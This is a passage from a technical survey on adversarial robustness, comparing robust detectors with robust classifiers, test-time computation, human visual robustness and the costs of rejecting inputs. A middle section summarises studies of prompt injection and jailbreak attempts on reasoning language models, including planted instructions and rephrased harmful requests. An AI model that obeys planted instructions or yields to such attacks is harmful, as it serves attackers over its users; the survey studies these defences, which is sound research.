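### Current classifiers and detectors

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 186 entries, the newest from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ImageNet classifier has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. Both use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal features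 around their average values.

Several detector claims in Tramèr's survey imply classifiers that would still set records today. The ImageNet detector with 76% at 10/255 implies a classifier with 76% at 5/255, which would do at least as well at the smaller distance of 4/255. That is more than the 62% on the leaderboard and the 71% that Zaremba and colleagues cite. The CIFAR-10 detectors with 80% at 26/255 and 81% at 20/255 also imply classifiers that would beat the leaderboard's best at 8/255.

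Researchers have kept proposing new detectors since Tramèr's survey. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack's effect on a network often grows abruptly between two layers. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, this growth exceeded its normal range in about 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly altered ones, each compared with its clean original. A detector based on this pattern works well against standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about it could look for image changes whose effect grows more evenly from layer to layer.

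*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network, the verifier, to recover the original labels of attacked images. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. In the tests, attackers know about both networks and try to fool both at once. On CIFAR-10, when attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 57% of the attacked images that fool the classifier also get past the verifier. When attacks are instead limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, about 96% do.

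The detector rejects about 5.6% of clean images, and the classifier mislabels 7%. Tramèr's bound then gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255. The true figure may be higher, because the 57% leaves out images on which the attack failed to fool the classifier, or lower, because a better attack might get more images past the detector. If the 30% is accurate, running Theorem 4's search on this detector would guarantee a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, where ordinary classifiers already reach 79%.

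The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 classifier has 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 when used as a detector. Comparing it with Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector is a little unfair because they used a much smaller network. Palumbo and colleagues' combination of rejection and transduction comes close to 75% at the same distance. But Theorem 5 allows a detector at 8/255 to match the best classifier at 4/255, which has at least 79% robust accuracy. These detectors' results stay within that factor of two in distance, so no computational separation is needed to explain them.

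### What a benchmark could show about a separation

If a detector did better at 8/255 than every known classifier at 4/255, and informed attackers failed for years to break it, that would be a reason to suspect a separation but wouldn't establish one. An attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robust accuracy, so the detector's true accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount. A separation also requires every efficient classifier to fail, and leaderboards include only those already built, so someone might still find a better one.

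Polynomial time also has no strict meaning for a dataset with a single image size, such as CIFAR-10. One could measure how the computation needed to defend images grows with resolution, but measurements at a few sizes wouldn't distinguish exponential growth from a high-degree polynomial.

Measurements are more useful for ruling things out. One successful attack refutes a claim that a detector is robust. An efficient classifier that does as well at $\epsilon/2$ as the best possible detector does at $\epsilon$ would show that the dataset has no gap at that distance. With a robust detector, researchers could also test the search in Theorem 4 directly. They could take an attacked image that the detector rejects and use a fast optimiser to look for an accepted image nearby. If the optimiser usually succeeded, they would have a practical robust classifier. If it usually failed, even though the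 original image is nearby and accepted, they would have an example of the kind of hard search that a separation needs. But this experiment requires a better detector than the ones above.

### Extra computation for each answer

The closest existing experiments are on defences that do extra computation on each input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Some alter the input before classifying it, which resembles the search in Theorem 4, and others adjust the network. The nine defences take between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the underlying network.

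All nine were less robust than their inventors had reported. Four made networks that were already robust less so. One of these lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% while taking 40 times as long. Another of the nine left its network's robust accuracy unchanged at 66.6%, although the reported figure was 79.2%. The remaining four started from networks with almost no robustness. The most successful of these raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7% using 176 times as much computation, but its reported figure was 69.7%.

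The original tests were often too weak because an attacker has to account for a long computation whose outcome is hard to predict. In one case, the researchers reused images from an attack on the underlying network. When an attack fails, the software returns the original image, so most of the "attacked" images were clean.

These failures don't show that the search in Theorem 4 is hard. That search has a guarantee because it looks for an image that a robust detector accepts, whereas these defences optimise other quantities, and an attacker can often exploit the difference. An exhaustive search would also increase computation by far more than a factor of 518.

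Results for language models are more encouraging. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In one type of task, the model must solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker can write anything. For an attack of fixed strength, the success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to make o1-preview violate a policy at the lowest reasoning level and 23 at the highest. Longer reasoning made little difference when the attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it was no longer clearly forbidden.

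The arithmetic task is computationally easy to defend, since a short program could delete everything between the markers and solve the problem. Extra reasoning makes the model more likely to ignore the text between the markers and solve the problem, as the program would every time. The task also has no perturbation distance, so there is no $\epsilon/2$ at which to compare a detector with a classifier.

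*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in 12 openly available models. One model's success rate at ignoring planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75% when its reasoning limit increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Resistance to harmful requests stayed roughly constant.

The results reverse if the attacker can read the reasoning and wins whenever forbidden material appears anywhere in it, though the final answers may still be improving. By this measure, another model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues explain that if each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens contains a harmful one is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

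On images, where perturbation distance does apply, the gains are smaller. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on 200 images that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to attack Google's Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%, even though the attack wasn't designed for o1.

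McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust. They gave the same 200 images to three related models. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% in the model with no adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% in the one with a little, and from 62% to 73% in the one with a lot. Only the last two gains were statistically significant. But the first two gains differ by just six images, so this is weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

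McDonald and colleagues' experiments with attackers who have full access to the model are more convincing. They used a crude form of extra computation, repeating in the prompt a sentence that contradicts the attacker's goal. Against the most robust model, the attack needed an average of 25 optimisation steps to succeed without the sentence and 63 with five copies of it. For the model without adversarial training, the number rose only from 6 to 7. In these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. At 16/255, no attack on the most robust model succeeded within 100 steps, with or without the extra text.

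## Whether natural data could show the gap, and what rejection costs

Every task known to separate detection from classification is artificial. It is an open question whether a task using photographs or recordings could also separate them. The main reason to doubt it is that people classify such data quickly and seem to do so robustly.

### What human vision shows

Bubeck and colleagues observed that humans seem to be robust classifiers with a low but nonzero error rate. Tramèr adds that if people can correctly classify natural images despite small perturbations, some efficient natural process must be able to classify them robustly. In that case, natural images can't show a computational separation for perturbations of that size, because a separation requires that no efficient robust classifier exists.

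A gap in learning is still possible, since a robust detector could be easy to learn while a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. The brain was shaped by evolution and years of looking at a moving, three-dimensional world, so it is weak evidence of what a program can learn from 50,000 small photographs.

Human robustness is hard to measure. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people get about 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If that is right, people already match the slow classifier that a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would guarantee. But the study's attacks were designed to fool a network, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as detector results based on fixed attacks, and people's true robust accuracy could be lower.

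Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closer to a real attack on people. They used adversarially trained networks to design the perturbations, then showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. At a Euclidean distance of 30 from the original image, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks had almost no effect.

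A distance of 30 is large, however. It amounts to about 20/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over all 150,528 of them. A limit of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean distance of at most about 12. The experiment shows that human robustness has a limit, but not that it fails at the distances used in benchmarks.

People do better with more time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants studied pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked. They made errors on 13.5% of images with perturbations of up to 32/255, against 8.9% when the same perturbations were turned upside down, which destroys most of their effect on networks. In other experiments, participants saw two altered versions of one image and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Even when the perturbations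 were small, they picked the version that networks scored higher for that class a few percentage points more often than chance.

There are also doubts about the standard limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks within it "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. And people's ability to cope with ordinary distortions isn't evidence of worst-case robustness. According to *LAION-C* (2025), the best vision models now match or beat people on many such distortions, yet attackers still fool them. (People keep an advantage on some others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that with heavy geometric patterns laid over the images, the best models missed about 13% of those that people got right.)

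People are probably efficient robust classifiers for most photographs under small perturbations. Under larger perturbations, where people fail but a slow classifier might not, we can't tell from human vision whether an efficient robust classifier exists.

Current robust networks don't seem to have learned to classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers agrees with any given person. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to generate the images, are more informative.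 These classifiers agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This fits the view that a better classifier exists and that the difficulty is in learning it.

### Would a hard image task give us cryptography?

Degwekar and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that natural tasks are hard in the way the constructed ones are. They prove a converse to their constructions, showing that a task that is hard to classify robustly yields a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs yielded one.

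Their Theorem 9.1 concerns tasks with two labels, say cats and dogs. It makes two assumptions:

- Some classifier is robust at a distance $d$ on at least 90% of clean inputs with each label.
- A single efficient attack, which changes inputs by at most $d$, holds every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy.

The proof compares attacked photographs of cats with attacked photographs of dogs. The robust classifier answers "cat" on at least 90% of the attacked cats and at most 10% of the attacked dogs, so the two distributions are very different. But an efficient program with at most 60% accuracy answers "cat" at rates that differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two. By a standard theorem, any two distributions that are this different but this hard for efficient programs to distinguish can be used to construct a one-way function.

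The idea behind that theorem is to treat making an attacked photograph as a function. Its input is the label and all the random choices made in generating and attacking the photograph. Its output is the attacked photograph, which is easy to compute from the input. Few attacked photographs could have come from both labels, so a program that could work backwards from one to a typical input behind it would usually learn the label. No efficient program can learn the label that reliably, so the function is hard to invert.

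The theorem by Degwekar and colleagues requires an efficient program that generates the clean data. They mention this requirement in their outline but leave it out of the formal statement. It can't be dropped, because their task based on an average-case hard function satisfies both of the other assumptions without any unproven conjecture. Without the requirement, the theorem would therefore prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has done.

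The informal version of the theorem is about efficient robust classifiers that are hard to learn. But the formal proof doesn't require the classifier to be efficient, so it also covers computational separations in which one attack defeats every efficient classifier, as random bit flips do in the linear-code task.

Some tasks would also come close to giving public-key encryption. To send a secret bit, the sender would take a fresh photograph of a cat or a dog, depending on the bit, and run the attack on it. The receiver would then read the bit with the robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the sender would still need a supply of fresh examples, and that someone would have to create the task together with its robust classifier. Natural tasks don't come with one.

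The theorem's conclusion isn't implausible in itself, since most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, but finding one in pictures of animals would be surprising. Degwekar and colleagues suggest, optimistically, that where a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can learn it, and researchers just haven't found the algorithm yet. There is some support for this on very simple data, though photographs are far more complicated. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm for data from smooth distributions with a single peak. For any fixed accuracy, it runs in polynomial time and learns a classifier that makes nearly as few errors as the best flat boundary and has few inputs close to a change of label.

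As Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem is also seriously limited because it applies only if the same attack works against all efficiently learned classifiers. Attacks on image networks are usually tailored to one network, and it's possible that every efficient classifier has weaknesses but no two have exactly the same ones. Nobody knows whether hardness of that kind implies any cryptography. For each time limit $T$, a minimax argument gives one attack that defeats all classifiers running within $T$. But the attack may need more time than $T$, so it may not give a one-way function, which has to be easier to compute than to invert.

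A natural task could therefore be hard to classify robustly without having cryptographic consequences. The theorem is a reason to doubt that photographs behave like the linear-code task, but it isn't evidence against a gap where each classifier fails in a different way.

### What the data would have to be like

Natural data might show the gap because clean inputs may be easier to recognise than to restore. The linear-code task shows it because a fast test recognises clean inputs exactly, inputs with different labels are far apart, and clean inputs contain almost no harmless noise. The gap also requires that damaged inputs be hard to restore. Photographs meet the distance condition fairly well but the others badly.

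*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. Apart from a few noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times the usual attack limits. For MNIST, the limit it used was 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the two closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart.

These are distances between images in the dataset, and other images could be closer together. In the 8,000-bit linear code, for example, two random inputs with different labels typically differ in about 4,000 positions, but the closest pairs differ in only about 2,360, so anyone who measured a sample would overestimate the minimum separation.

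Classification can be hard even when the classes are far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any example of its own class, so comparing it with its nearest neighbour gives the wrong label. The linear code is an extreme case, because a new input is about 4,000 flips from nearly every training example of either label.

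Nobody has an exact test for whether a photograph is clean, and it is hard to see how there could be one. Sensor noise and compression shift pixel values slightly in almost every photograph. The separation on the linear code holds only if harmless noise changes at most a vanishing fraction of the bits, whereas a camera disturbs nearly all of them. A detector for photographs therefore has to accept many slightly different images of each scene, and an attacker can search among them for one that the classifier gets wrong.

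Photographs may also be too easy to restore to show the gap. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so one can often estimate a damaged pixel from those around it. This similarity is like sparse parity checks, which help a decoder correct errors, unlike the dense ones in the linear-code task. This is only an analogy, since restoring most of the pixels doesn't guarantee the right label.

Recent detectors don't yet provide evidence to the contrary. Yun and colleagues added theirs to an adversarially trained classifier and reported that robust accuracy rose from 55.9% to 83.1% under an attack that takes the detector into account. The detector flagged 73% of attacked images overall but, judging from the accuracy figures, only about 62% of those that fooled the classifier. If the 83.1% held up against every attack, with rejected clean images counted as errors, it would imply that there is a slow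 classifier just as accurate at half the distance. One adaptive attack isn't enough to establish that the figure would hold up.

### Checksums and signatures

Digital files fit the conditions better than photographs, because storage and transmission systems remove the noise before anyone reads the file. Many files also carry a checksum, a short number computed from the contents that reveals accidental damage but doesn't stop a deliberate attacker. If flipping one bit changes the label, the attacker can flip it and update a 32-bit checksum to match, using at most 33 flips in total. Files with different labels are then too close together for the detector to be robust.

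A digital signature solves this problem against attackers who can't forge one. If a camera signed every photograph it took, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% clean accuracy could check the signatures and reject every altered file, however large the change, without losing any clean accuracy. The best classifier on the public leaderboard, which never rejects, is about 75% accurate under perturbations of up to 8/255. Detection would therefore have a large practical advantage, using tools that already exist.

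But it wouldn't be a computational separation. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature, and the 75% is only the record among known classifiers, so it doesn't limit what other efficient classifiers can achieve. If people are robust at 8/255, a much better efficient classifier exists.

The signature also protects only the file. Cropping or compressing the photograph makes the signature invalid, so the detector would reject many harmless copies. If someone puts stickers on a traffic sign, a photograph of the altered sign would still have a valid signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can benefit from limits on the attacker's computing power. Tasks that use signed files plainly can, but the benefit doesn't extend to changes made to an object before it is photographed.

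Engineers choose codes with fast decoders for radio signals and storage media because they want to correct errors as well as detect them. These codes are therefore not natural examples of the linear-code task, which needs a code that is hard to decode. There is little reason to use such a code outside cryptography.

### What a gap would change

If a natural task had a computational gap, Tramèr's theorem would be a weaker check on claims about detectors, because a robust detector would not imply an efficient robust classifier. Someone could correctly report excellent detection even if no usable classifier had comparable robustness.

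An efficient detector would still imply an inefficient robust classifier, so limits on robust classification that come from the data would still apply to detectors. A claim that a detector beats such a limit would be as suspicious as it is now.

A gap would matter more for what researchers choose to work on. Tramèr asks whether it makes sense to study both robust detection and robust classification, given that progress on one implies progress on the other unless slow computation makes more robustness possible. If there is a gap, studying both would make sense, because efficient detectors could reach a level of robustness that no efficient classifier could. Developers of systems that are allowed to refuse inputs would then have good reason to prefer detectors.

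### What rejection costs

Robust risk with detection counts every rejection of an altered input as a success, so it leaves out most of the harm that rejections do. The detector from the beginning labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly. An attacker can make it mislabel 100 of those 950 and reject another 400. If the attacker leaves alone the 50 images that the detector didn't label correctly, the detector labels 450 images correctly, mislabels 120 and rejects 430.

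Compared with a classifier that never refuses and gets 300 of the 1,000 wrong under attack, the detector gives 180 fewer wrong answers but refuses 430 times. It is the better choice only if a refusal is less than about 42% as bad as a wrong answer.

The consequences of rejecting an input depend heavily on the application. Zhang and colleagues list autonomous driving, content moderation, biometric authentication and access control among the services that need protection. An access-control system that rejects a face scan can require a second scan or a PIN, and a moderation system can put a rejected post in a queue. A car can't postpone its decision, and Garg and colleagues give traffic-sign recognition as an example of a task where rejection isn't an option. If the car brakes whenever its detector rejects a sign, anyone can make it brake by putting a few stickers on a sign.

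Rejection is especially useful to attackers who only want to disrupt a service. They can flip one bit of every input to make the parity-check detector reject everything, which stops the service completely. The detector's robust risk is still zero because it never gives a wrong answer.

Someone also has to handle the rejected inputs, most of which will usually be harmless. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector rejects about 5.6% of clean images, so a service that handles a million clean images a day would get about 56,000 false alarms daily. If attackers also send 1,000 adversarial images that day and the detector catches them all, attacks make up less than 2% of the rejected images.

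Human reviewers only need to label an image correctly, which people do well when perturbations are small. They don't need to detect the tampering, which is harder. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people detected small perturbations poorly and did much better at 8/255. In effect, the reviewer replaces the slow search in Theorem 4, and the detector and reviewer together form a robust classifier that eventually answers every input. The attacker controls how much of the reviewer's time this takes. The arrangement fails for perturbations large enough to mislead people and for tasks people can't do, such as decoding an 8,000-bit string.

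Passing rejected inputs to a larger model avoids the labour, but then the larger model has to be robust. Developers also want the detector to use little computing power, ideally much less than the system behind it, which can limit what it catches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that some language models can't be protected from harmful prompts by any filter with much less computing power than the model.
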